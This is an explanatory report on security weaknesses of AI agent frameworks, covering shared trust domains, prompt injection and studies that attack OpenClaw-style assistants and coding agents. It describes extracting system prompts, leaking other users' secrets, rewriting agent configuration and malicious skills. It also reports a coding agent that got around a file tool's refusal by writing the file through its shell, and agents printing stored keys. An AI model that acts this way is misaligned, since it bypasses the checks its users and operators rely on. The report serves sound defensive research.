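# Security failure modes of application-level AI agent frameworks: isolation, memory, tools, audit and multi-agent operation

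## How an agent framework works and what shares its process

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. A tool is a function that the model can call through other software, such as one that reads a file, searches the web, sends an email or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. Developers usually build this software on an agent framework, a reusable package that runs the loop, keeps the agent's memory, connects its tools and coordinates multiple agents when a task needs them. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) lists planning, memory, tool use and action execution as the capabilities that a framework typically supports. Most frameworks run all of this inside one program with one set of permissions, so an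 error or an attack in any part can affect anything the program can access.

Agent frameworks differ considerably in how they organize work. In LangGraph, made by LangChain, the developer lays out a workflow as a graph. LangChain describes the graph as nodes and edges over a shared state, where steps of ordinary code can alternate with model-driven steps. CrewAI gives each agent a role and has the agents collaborate. Semantic Kernel and the newer Agent Framework, both from Microsoft, compose workflows and route tool calls for business software. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classes all four as orchestration frameworks.

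OpenClaw is closer to a finished assistant than to a toolkit for building one. It runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through chat apps and works with the user's files, email, calendar and web accounts. Users extend it by installing skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a particular kind of task. The project began in November 2025 and had more than 360,000 GitHub stars by May 2026, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

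Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are products too, but they do the work of a framework. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a developer's machine they read and write files, run shell commands, fetch web pages and start sub-agents, which each do part of a task. They also call outside services through MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

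### The agent loop

In a hypothetical case, an employee in an accounts department has an agent that reads supplier invoices in one folder and enters each total into one online accounting service. She runs it on her work computer under her own account, with all her permissions, because that is how it installs.

Pirch and colleagues break the working of such an agent into three steps. It begins with an event: a chat message, a signal from another program or a scheduled time, here the nine o'clock run. The framework checks that the sender may address the agent at all. It then gathers the context, which is all the text that the model receives at one step. The main part of the context is the system prompt *p*, and Pirch and colleagues write its assembly as

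*p* = *f*(*I*, *M*, *T*, *S*, *C*)

where *I* is the agent's identity (its name, manner and standing instructions), *M* the stored memory that bears on this event, *T* the available tools, *S* the descriptions of the installed skills and *C* the history of the current session. The function *f* assembles these into text. The event itself becomes the user prompt.

The framework then starts a loop. It sends both prompts to the model as a list of messages and appends the reply to the list. If the reply names a tool and its arguments, the framework parses the request, runs the tool, appends the result and sends the whole list back to the model. The invoice agent might go through the loop four times for each invoice: list the folder, read a file, submit the total, read the confirmation. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the framework reaches a maximum number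 of rounds.

Finally, the framework returns an answer to the user, who may see only part of what happened. The transcript, which records the session's messages, tool calls and results, can contain sensitive data that the answer leaves out.

This loop does not enforce any separation between text from different sources. The employee's instructions, the tool descriptions, an old note from memory and the contents of a supplier's PDF all end up in the same list, and the model picks the next tool call based on the whole list. A skill describes how to reach a goal, but the tool calls it leads to can vary with the model, task or surrounding context. The security guidance that frameworks usually write into the system prompt is also just text, and Pirch and colleagues note that later context can bypass it.

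### One process, one trust domain

A process is a running program with its own memory, open files and network connections. The operating system starts it under a user account, whose permissions determine which files it may read or change. Operating systems separate processes from one another but usually don't separate the parts of a single process, so one function in a program can generally access the data of another.

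In an agent framework, the reasoning loop, memory store, tool code, service credentials and open connections commonly share one process. They form a trust domain, a set of components that can read and change one another's data without a check. Pirch and colleagues write that in many OpenClaw-style agents, the model shares one "application-level trust domain" with the code that runs its tools, keeps its memory and opens its files. "Application-level" means that code or instructions inside the agent's own program enforce any rules that exist.

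OpenClaw loads native plugins into its own process. Its advisory on version 2026.2.17 and earlier explained that plugins already have the same operating-system privileges as the main program, and that the helper functions it gives them for running commands are a convenience, not a sandbox boundary. OpenClaw responded by documenting this limit and advising users to install only plugins they trust. LangGraph shares data with tools by design. According to LangChain's *ToolRuntime* reference, if a tool's author declares one extra parameter, the framework automatically passes the tool the current graph state, the configuration and the run context, even if the tool only adds numbers.

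Even software that developers add to control agents can run in the same process as those agents. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, checks agents' actions against policies, but its policy engine shares a process with the agents it governs. Zou and colleagues quote the toolkit's description of itself as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

Many tools start a separate process. A shell command, for example, runs in a child process with its own memory, so it cannot simply read the variables of the agent's program. But by default the operating system runs the child under its parent's account, so the command can open whatever that account can open. The child also gets a copy of the parent's environment variables, the named settings in which many programs keep service keys. A check inside the framework can inspect the arguments of the tool call, but Zou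 and colleagues point out that a process the tool then starts may go beyond what the check covered.

Li and colleagues describe the result in terms of a processor's privilege rings, where the core of the operating system runs in ring 0 and ordinary programs run in ring 3. Whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, "in effect at ring 0", and there is no ring 3 for untrusted data. The comparison slightly overstates the agent's privileges, since it has the user's authority, not the operating system's. On a personal computer, though, the user's authority covers nearly everything the user cares about.

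Some frameworks do use sandboxes, which limit the files, processes and networks a program can reach. IronClaw, a security-minded reimplementation of OpenClaw, runs some of its tools in a sandbox, while Nvidia's NemoClaw sandboxes a whole OpenClaw agent. Coding agents also offer sandboxes and approval prompts. Li and colleagues accept that such measures restrict the agent's authority at its boundary, but find that they don't add a second privilege level inside it. Tools also still share the agent's context. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate attempt, in any of the four agents they studied, to keep one tool's output away from the next tool.

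### Why developers build it this way

There are sound engineering reasons, unrelated to security, for connecting an agent's parts with function calls inside one program. A function call is about the simplest connection there is, with no message format, second login or list of permissions to maintain. LangChain advises developers to pass database connections, user identities and configuration into the agent at run time for its tools to use, because this makes the tools easier to test, reuse and adapt. The same mechanism lets a tool read and write long-term memory.

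Pirch and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's rapid adoption to its convenience for users and easy setup. Portability is also a factor. Nanobot, a deliberately small agent in the same style, ships with its sandbox off because the sandbox works only on Linux and the project also supports Windows and macOS.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. It treats the gateway, the component that receives messages and applies policy, as one trust domain with the devices paired to it. By default, the agent may run commands on these machines without asking, which the document calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". It recommends that people who do not trust one another run separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts. This approach is coherent as long as everything the agent reads comes from trusted people,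 which is not the case if it reads suppliers' invoices. The document also tells operators to assume that others can manipulate the model.

Li and colleagues add a historical explanation. Operating systems gained their protections one by one, each against a specific threat, because their designers assumed that a running program may be hostile. Agents gained the matching functions within about three years, while their developers treated the model as a cooperative component. Anderson made much the same complaint about commercial computers in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. He wrote that their designers had assumed a benign environment, so the controls contained accidents but did not withstand attacks.

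### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A permission is one allowed form of access, so reading a file and writing to it are separate permissions. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They saw its main purpose as limiting the damage from an accident or error. The hypothetical invoice agent has far more privileges than its job requires.

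| Resource | What the task requires | What the employee's account allows |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | Read | Read, change, delete |
| Accounting service | Enter totals | Everything the employee may do there |
| Her other files | Nothing | Read, change, delete |
| Saved passwords and keys | One key for the accounting service, one for the model | Every key stored where her programs can read it |
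| Network | The accounting service and the model's provider | Any address her computer can reach |

The excess would matter less if the model acted only on its user's instructions. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. The article compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands through a web form. SQL injection can be prevented because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model can't enforce that separation because it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite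 possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated. Designers should therefore plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The expression comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about the computing company Tymshare. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost its billing information. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and had no way to keep them apart. Hardy's solution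 was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only where the user's own ticket allowed.

Li and colleagues regard prompt injection through outside content as this same problem, and conclude that it calls for the missing operating-system mechanism, not a new theory. David C holds that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but not a language model. The two positions are closer than they look, because capabilities would limit the damage from an injection even though they would not prevent it. The invoice agent's model could still follow a sentence in a supplier's PDF, but with one ticket for reading the folder and one for entering totals, the agent could do little more than enter a false total.

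### Mistaken and compromised agents

Hardy does not record whether the user at Tymshare meant any harm, and the damage to the billing file was the same either way. With agents, it is more important to distinguish error from attack. A mistaken agent does harm without an attacker, as when the invoice agent misreads a decimal comma or tidies a folder that nobody asked it to touch. A compromised agent is steered by someone other than the user, which can take little skill. According to OpenClaw, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

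An agent that makes a mistake and an agent steered by an attacker can reach the same files and services, because permissions attach to the process and not to the reason for an action. The agent steered by an attacker is harder to stop. A warning, an approval prompt or a check in a single tool will catch many mistakes, but an attacker who meets such a check can try another route. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that unprotected systems commonly had features to prevent mistakes, and thought it wrong to claim that these provided any security.

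### Anderson's three criteria

Security researchers still go back to Anderson's study for a stricter standard. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, so the study assumed a malicious user with legitimate access. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every access a program makes to data, devices or other programs. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, and the system must always invoke it. It must also be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

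Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify.

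Li and colleagues apply the same test to current agent defences. A rule in the system prompt, such as an instruction to stay in one folder, fails on every count because the model may not follow it, injected text in the same context can override it, and nobody can establish beforehand what the model will do with it. Checks outside the model do better. Li and colleagues rate hooks, pieces of code that intercept each tool call, as tamper-proof and impossible to bypass, though any check protects only the paths it covers. That rating holds against text in the context but is less secure against a plugin in the same process, which shares a trust domain with the hook and may be able to change it. Zou and colleagues conclude that agents need their own operating system.

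### The five failures

The single trust domain leads to five failures. Weak isolation lets tool code, or whoever steers the agent, reach files and secrets belonging to other tasks or people. Tool overreach occurs when an agent uses actions or permissions beyond what the task requires, whether by error or by design. An agent has opaque memory when it stores text and later acts on it without a reliable record of where the text came from. Where auditability is poor, the agent can alter the records of its own actions, and its work may continue after an order to stop. A swarm (several agents that exchange messages or share state) is unsafe when one agent's error or compromise can spread to the others through the messages they accept and the authority they share.

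## What surveys and tests found across current frameworks

The five failures follow from the design that most agent frameworks share. Three studies from 2026 supply most of the evidence on how many projects have added protections and whether attacks succeed on those that haven't. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, classified 70 agent projects by reading their code or public documents. Li and colleagues looked for agent counterparts to 116 operating-system mechanisms and ran experiments on three coding agents. Pirch and colleagues attacked four assistants of the OpenClaw type. Each study measured something different, so the results can't be combined into a single failure rate.

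### Isolation and audit in 70 projects

Wei fixed the list of projects on 23 March 2026, after searching code repositories, following references and working outward from projects already on the list. A project normally qualified if it had more than about 500 lines of code and at least one feature beyond a simple model call, such as tool integration, memory or safety controls. Sixty-seven of the 70 projects are open source. For the other three, Wei relied on public material, including a leaked copy of Claude Code's source and descriptions of Codex.

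AI agents helped navigate and read the code under a fixed written procedure. Human researchers checked the evidence before classifying each project, and a second look at 15 projects gave 94% initial agreement. In the code of several projects that had seemed to allow deep nesting of sub-agents, Wei found explicit limits.

Wei gives these shares for isolation and for audit, meaning the records a project keeps of security-relevant events:

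| Feature | Level | Share of projects | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None | 17% | Tools run directly on the host with full privileges |
| Isolation | Separate child processes | 45% | Partial separation, with basic resource limits |
| Isolation | Containers | 31% | Tools run in a container with its own view of files and network |
| Isolation | WebAssembly sandbox | 7% | Tools run in a small virtual machine and get only the capabilities it grants |
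| Audit | None | 40% | No explicit record of security events |
| Audit | Basic logging | 35% | Simple text logs |
| Audit | Structured | 20% | Records of actions, actors and times |
| Audit | Tamper-evident | 5% | Cryptographic records that reveal later changes |

Separate child processes are the most common form of isolation, but they offer limited protection because a child normally keeps its parent's user account. If the invoice agent read PDFs in a child process, the agent might keep running after a crash there, but the child could still open the employee's other files. Projects that use child processes and projects with no isolation together make up about 62% of the sample.

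Audit records are weaker still, as three quarters of the projects keep only basic logs or none, and about one in twenty has a record that would reveal tampering. Wei's audit category covers explicit records of security events, so a project classed as having no audit may still save transcripts.

These shares are approximate. Wei published them without counts, and some match no whole number of projects. One share is 45%, but 31 of 70 projects is 44% and 32 is 46%. The shares also describe what the code offers, which may differ from what people run. Nanobot, for example, has a sandbox, but it is off by default.

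Wei also reports that isolation and governance tend to go together. Every project with containers had a policy engine, a component that applies set rules to decide whether an action may go ahead, against 23% of the projects without containers. The direction is plausible, but the accompanying statistics are inconsistent. Wei defines support as the share of all projects that have both features and reports 0.89 for this pair. Since only 31% of the projects use containers, the support can't exceed 0.31. A second statistic, lift, compares the observed overlap with the overlap that two unrelated features would have:

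lift(*A*, *B*) = *P*(*A* and *B*) / (*P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*))

Wei reports a lift of 3.4, but the published percentages imply a positive but weaker association, with a lift of about 2.1. On those percentages, the share of projects with a policy engine would be 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.23, or about 0.47, and the lift would be 0.31 / (0.31 × 0.47).

### Operating-system mechanisms that agents lack

Li and colleagues began with operating-system textbooks because a survey of existing features can't easily show which features are missing everywhere. From the textbooks, they listed 116 mechanisms in 19 groups, such as processes, files, networking and identity. The list led them to ask, for example, whether agents have a trustworthy clock. Existing classifications of attacks had no category for this.

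For each mechanism, they looked for a counterpart in the documentation of Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and two open agent platforms, OpenHands and AutoGPT. They also read source code where it was open and searched research papers from 2022 to 2026. They excluded the model and its context, which they treat as the agent's processor, and judged only the software and host resources around it. Each mechanism then received a verdict:

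| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | The agent has an equivalent, so existing defences carry over | Reading files | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids | A check on file paths in one tool that the shell bypasses | 26 |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
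| Mutated | A counterpart exists but behaves differently, so the usual reasoning fails | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its running state | 14 |
| Novel | The problem has no operating-system precedent | Tokens, a computing resource that is also money | 9 |

These numbers sum to 125 because nine of the 116 mechanisms have a second label, "novel". Every mechanism is labelled isomorphic, degraded, missing or mutated. Of the nine novel ones, six are missing, two are mutated and one is degraded.

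Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system appears protected. They use Anderson's three criteria to distinguish it from "isomorphic", so a rule that exists only in the system prompt counts as degraded.

The gaps are concentrated in four groups. All six mechanisms for limiting and accounting for resources are missing, as are nine of the twelve for files, five of the six for networking and six of the eight for persistent state. Of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms, seven are ordinary functions. The other four are protections that act at the agent's boundary with the host computer: hooks, separate memory for each process, virtual machines and sandboxes.

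The figure of 65 depends partly on how finely the list divides the mechanisms. At least five of the missing entries repeat gaps listed elsewhere, such as the absence of crash reports. Without those five, 60 of 111 mechanisms would be missing, which is still more than half. The mechanisms also differ greatly in importance. For example, a missing privilege boundary affects almost every attack, whereas a missing debugger inconveniences developers.

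A larger limit is that most of the verdicts rest on the researchers' reading of documentation and design. Experiments support 25 verdicts and published work on agents supports 10, with three in both groups. Li and colleagues describe the other 84 as arguments about where enforcement takes place, not observations. A "missing" verdict means that they found no counterpart, so a single piece of code that contains one could overturn it.

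*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain et al., 2026) similarly audited three frameworks that developers use to build their own agents: LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK. It tested them against six containment principles, derived from a model of how the parts of an agent fit together, and found no native compliance in any of the three. The result depends on the researchers' choice of standard, but it suggests that developers who want these protections have to add them themselves.

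### Thirteen experiments on coding agents

It is often unclear from the documentation whether code enforces a limit or the model is only told to respect it. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, chosen mainly to test such cases. The experiments fall into three groups: where a boundary takes effect, who writes the records an agent later relies on, and what tasks and sub-agents inherit.

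Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. The researchers gave the task on the command line and afterwards inspected the container's files, running processes and saved sessions. They did not rely on the tools' output, which could be wrong. One tool, for example, printed "deleted" after the agent's software had refused the command. They counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it.

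The experiments used up to three kinds of run. In a scripted run, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the surrounding software would stop an action regardless of the model. In a real-model run, a model chose its own actions, and the researchers repeated each combination of product and settings five times. In one experiment on permission monitors, which judge whether an agent's action may proceed, a script acted as the agent and a model acted as the monitor.

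A model may behave well even when no protection forces it to. In some scripted runs, a write to a file destroyed a change that someone else had just made. Real models kept the change in all 99 valid runs, because they reread the file or appended to it. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it would not stop a compromised agent from destroying the change.

Of the 25 mechanisms tested, 16 results matched the earlier analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed the verdict from "missing" to "degraded". Li and colleagues argue that if the 84 untested verdicts changed at the same 8% rate, at least half of all 116 mechanisms would still be missing. About seven verdicts would change, reducing the number of missing mechanisms from 65 to 58. But the researchers favoured mechanisms that could not be settled from documentation, so the rate may not apply to the rest.

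Five repetitions also leave considerable uncertainty. To estimate the true success rate behind a small number of runs, Li and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions. When all *n* runs succeed, the lower end of its 95% range is

*n* / (*n* + 1.96²)

For five successes in five runs, the lower end of the interval is 0.57, so the result is compatible with a behaviour that occurs in only 57% of runs. Raising the lower end to 0.95 would take 73 successes in a row. Li and colleagues therefore report that they saw no exception in five runs, and don't conclude that a result always holds. The scripted runs don't have this problem, because the same script run against the same software version gives the same outcome.

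All three products ran the same OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, in the tests. Claude Code and Gemini CLI normally run models from their own makers, so the real-model results don't describe those two products as most people use them. The tests also covered several permission modes, and some of the worst results occurred only in bypass mode, which skips the usual approvals. In Codex CLI's default mode, for instance, an operating-system sandbox blocked writes outside the project folder.

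### Sixteen attacks on four assistants

Pirch and colleagues tested whether an attacker can get past assistants' existing protections. They sorted OpenClaw-style agents into four groups and took the project with the most GitHub stars from each: OpenClaw from the full-featured group, IronClaw from the security-focused group, Nanobot from the minimal group, and NemoClaw from the wrappers, which run an existing agent inside a protected environment. They used the recommended settings, as a typical user would, which for Nanobot meant switching on the sandbox.

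The attacker in these tests knows the agent's source code and default configuration but has no direct access to the machine. In 11 of the 16 tests, the attacker is a peer, meaning a chat contact the agent already accepts. In the other five, the attacker supplies a malicious skill. Pirch and colleagues assumed that the procedure for accepting new contacts was secure, so the results don't show what a stranger could do.

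Each agent ran in a virtual machine, and before every test the researchers restored it to the same clean state. They watched the outcome through eBPF, a facility of the Linux kernel that lets small monitoring programs observe events such as file writes and network connections. A test counted as a success if the attacker reached the goal in any of three tries. The main results used Qwen3.5-122b-a10b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The table gives successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent:

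| Category | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | Nanobot | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 (1 inapplicable) |
| Isolation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 (2 inapplicable) |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network and message filtering | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Logging | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 (1 inapplicable) | 1 of 1 (1 inapplicable) |
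| All tests | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

Seven attacks succeeded against each of Nanobot and IronClaw, but fewer tests applied to IronClaw. The four that did not apply all involve malicious skills. Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's result to both deliberate security work and a smaller set of features. An agent that lacks a feature is safe from attacks on that feature, but a user who needs it may choose a different agent.

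Two attacks succeeded on all four assistants. In the first, one user obtained a secret that another user had told the agent. The agents did not effectively separate different people's sessions, so anyone who could talk to an agent could reach what others had told it. In the second, a user got the agent to message a third person who had not contacted it. The assistants are built to reply to people who write to them, but none had a control that stopped them from messaging anyone else.

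OpenClaw's developers could object that their trust model already calls for separate gateways for people who don't trust one another, so a leak between users is a known limit of the product and not a bug. Pirch and colleagues reply, in effect, that a system should be secure by default because ordinary users can't judge the consequences of its settings. Both positions are consistent with the test result. The trust model explains why the leak is possible, but it doesn't protect two colleagues who share an assistant and have never read the trust model.

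### What the sandboxes changed

The assistants differed most clearly in the sandboxing tests, which covered attempts to overwrite the agent's own code, extract its system prompt, read its environment variables, collect stored credentials and change its configuration. All five attempts worked on OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. One worked on IronClaw, one worked on NemoClaw, and none worked on Nanobot with its sandbox on.

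Comparing NemoClaw with OpenClaw is close to a controlled experiment, because NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container with a separate filter on network traffic. NemoClaw stopped five of the 16 attacks that had succeeded on OpenClaw alone: four of the sandboxing tests and the test that fetched an arbitrary web address. The attacks on other users' sessions, skills, memory and logs still succeeded. Much of what they targeted sits inside the container with the agent, so isolating the whole agent doesn't protect it. This agrees with the finding by Li and colleagues that agents' existing protections act at the boundary with the host. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers reached NemoClaw through a different chat service and had to fix a setup bug in it.

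Of the defences they compare, Li and colleagues rate only host sandboxes and two rule-based defences as meeting all three of Anderson's criteria. Pirch and colleagues found that minor mistakes let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt. A sandbox that is sound in principle can still have a gap in a particular product, so Anderson's demand for verification applies to each implementation separately.

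### How much depends on the model

Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in three tries is sensible when the attacker can simply ask again, but it is a poor estimate of how often the attack works. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. An attack that works one time in five would be recorded as a failure in about half of such tests, so a failed attack in the table doesn't prove that the agent is safe from it.

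Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models:

| Model | Successes on OpenClaw (16 tests) | Successes on IronClaw (12 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122b-a10b | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 11 | 7, one after a change to the prompt |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

They conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That holds for IronClaw but is hard to accept for OpenClaw, where the count fell from 16 to five. The two probably differ because IronClaw's software blocks the same attacks whatever the model does, while on OpenClaw the model's refusal is often the only obstacle. Even the two attacks that had succeeded on all four assistants became less reliable. With GPT-5.5, IronClaw returned only a redacted version of the other user's secret, and OpenClaw did not send the unsolicited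 message.

The lower numbers are not evidence that OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 is safe, because the researchers, to save money, did not adapt their prompts to overcome OpenClaw's refusals, as a determined attacker would. On IronClaw, a simple change got past Gemini-2.5-pro's refusal. GPT-5.5 still carried out the underlying action there and withheld only the secret, so the path to another user's data remained open. The result of 16 out of 16 is best read as a measure of what OpenClaw's own code prevents when the model cooperates with the attacker.

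### Features in the code and protection in use

Wei labels OpenClaw's safety mechanisms "Enterprise", the same as Claude Code's, but every attack Pirch and colleagues tried on OpenClaw succeeded. Both results can be correct because Wei classified mechanisms in the code, while Pirch and colleagues tested a default installation. They also found large gaps between OpenClaw's documented security plans and what its developers had built. A count of security features is therefore weak evidence about how well a framework protects its users.

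Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out of their study because they consider them more tightly controlled. The experiments by Li and colleagues partly support this view, since default settings blocked some actions. But in bypass mode, a write that Gemini CLI's file tool had refused succeeded through the shell. The two studies cover different products, so neither can confirm the other's individual results, but both found designs that check one route to a resource and leave another open.

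Individual results may not hold for later versions. By late April 2026, about five months after its first release, OpenClaw already had more than 100 CVEs (publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities). Pirch and colleagues counted five of them as critical and 41 as high-severity. They tested OpenClaw version 2026.4.15 and reported the weaknesses they found to the developers of all four assistants. Li and colleagues also tied their results to specific versions and notified the vendors. A developer can repair a faulty check in one release, but separating users' sessions or giving each tool its own permissions requires changing how the parts of the agent share data.

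## Weak isolation: files and secrets within the agent's reach

Isolation limits what one piece of software can read or change in another. An agent needs an outer boundary between its tools and the rest of the user's computer, and inner boundaries so that data from one person or task doesn't reach the next. Current frameworks often have a weak outer boundary and rarely have inner ones.

### What each level of isolation restricts

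Without isolation, a tool can read everything in the framework's memory, including other sessions' messages and the keys for connected services. Running the tool in a child process protects that memory from direct access, but the child normally runs under the parent's user account and inherits a copy of its environment variables.

A container gives a program its own view of the file system. The program cannot see a host folder unless the operator mounts it, or makes it available inside the container. If the operator mounts the user's whole home folder, the container protects almost nothing in it. Containers also share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let the program escape the container.

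A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, which removes most of that risk. The operator still decides which folders and keys it can access.

| Level | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The program's memory, the user's files, every key in either |
| Child process | Direct access to the parent's memory | The user's files, inherited environment variables, the network |
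| Container | Host files that the operator has not mounted, and the network if configured | Mounted folders, keys passed in, the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | The same, plus direct use of the host's kernel | Shared folders, keys passed in, host services that accept its requests |

A framework can also isolate individual tools. IronClaw runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox. According to Pirch and colleagues, sandboxed tools can reach only the agent's working folder and a list of approved web addresses. The sandbox covers tools the agent calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server.

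File parsing is worth isolating because a malicious PDF can exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. Li and colleagues looked for a separate, less privileged parser in two coding agents. Claude Code started a restricted helper process at every file read, even for plain text, so the helper did not appear to be a dedicated parser. They saw no helper in Gemini CLI. Their monitoring missed one of fifteen short-lived processes, so they could have missed a parser.

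### Path checks in tools and in processes

A framework can limit file access by checking the path inside a tool before the tool opens the file. The operating system can instead limit a whole process, which covers every tool the process runs and every child process it starts. The check inside a tool is simpler to add, but it doesn't restrict other tools.

Li and colleagues tested the limits on three coding agents' file access by having each agent try to write a harmless marker file outside its project folder, using both its file tool and its shell. At first, a script issued the tool calls.

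| Product | Limit in default mode | File tool in bypass mode | Shell in bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Sandbox enforced by the kernel | Writes the file | Writes the file |
| Claude Code | Approval prompt | Writes the file | Writes the file |
| Gemini CLI | Path check in the file tool | Refuses | Writes the file |

Gemini CLI had the strictest file tool of the three. It blocked the write even in bypass mode, and it recognized indirect ways of naming the same location. But with a real model in control, the agent wrote the file through its shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

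Nobody attacked the agent in these runs. The task required the file, and the model received the refusal as an ordinary tool result. A model might respond to such a refusal by stopping to ask the user, and the check would then catch a mistake. In this experiment, the model took another route to the file instead.

Li and colleagues write that none of the three products' limits applies once the agent uses a shell command. Their runs support this for bypass mode, where Codex CLI's sandbox is off. The claim is too broad for Codex CLI's default mode, because a kernel sandbox around the process should also restrict its shell, and the researchers report that this sandbox held. The result better supports the case for putting the limit on the process.

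### Settings files and stored keys

An agent's settings files deserve more protection than most files because they can determine what the agent may do in later sessions. All three coding agents could write to their settings files in bypass mode. Gemini CLI could also do so in an intermediate mode that Li and colleagues call "edits". In each of these cases, all five real-model runs gave the same result.

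Li and colleagues showed only that the files were writable, not that a product would adopt a changed setting, so their experiment does not show that an agent can grant itself new permissions. Pirch and colleagues provide some further evidence from their attacks on four assistants. A chat contact changed the configuration of OpenClaw and IronClaw but failed to change that of Nanobot and NemoClaw. NemoClaw builds its configuration into the container image, the fixed template from which the container starts, so the agent inside cannot rewrite it.

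Keys are often easier to reach than settings. On the systems Li and colleagues tested, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, and none of the three products prevented this. A tool in a child process can therefore get a key from another process's environment variables, even if its parent never held that key.

The researchers then asked a real model to read such a secret. The secret appeared in nine of 15 runs. The agent in Codex CLI printed it in all five of its runs and the agent in Claude Code in four of five, while the agent in Gemini CLI masked the value every time before printing it.

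Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's behaviour and not to any barrier in the products. Since all three products ran the same model, they presumably influenced it through their system prompts or tool descriptions. The gap between five and four runs is not meaningful at this sample size. Gemini CLI made no disclosures in five runs, but its true disclosure rate could still be as high as 43%, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval. Masking keeps the value out of the output, but the process can still read it.

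### What the invoice agent needs and what it holds

The effect of weak isolation is easiest to see by counting the files and secrets the agent can reach. Suppose that the invoice agent has 40 new invoices to enter this morning, and that the employee's programs can read her stored passwords. The numbers below are illustrative. One version of the agent runs its tools in child processes, and the other runs in a narrow container, with the invoice folder and the settings file mounted read-only and two keys passed in.

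| Item | Number | The task needs to | Child-process agent can | Container agent can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New invoices | 40 files | Read | Read, change, delete | Read |
| Older invoices, same folder | 1,160 files | – | Read, change, delete | Read |
| Payroll files | 300 files | – | Read, change, delete | – |
| Her other documents | 3,500 files | – | Read, change, delete | – |
| The agent's settings | 1 file | Read | Read, change, delete | Read |
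| Accounting service key | 1 secret | Use | Read and use | Read and use |
| Model provider key | 1 secret | Use | Read and use | Read and use |
| Email password | 1 secret | – | Read and use | – |
| Payroll password | 1 secret | – | Read and use | – |
| Bank password | 1 secret | – | Read and use | – |

With child processes, the agent can open 5,001 files for a job that requires 41, and it can change or delete all of them, although the job changes none. It also holds five secrets but needs only two. The container cuts the number of unneeded files from 4,960 to 1,160 and the number of unneeded secrets from three to zero.

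The agent can still reach the remaining 1,160 files because the old invoices share a folder with the new ones. Preventing this would require a separate folder for each morning's invoices. Whoever sets up the container could also mount the employee's entire documents folder to save trouble, which would bring the count back to 5,001. The container also can't limit what the accounting key permits.

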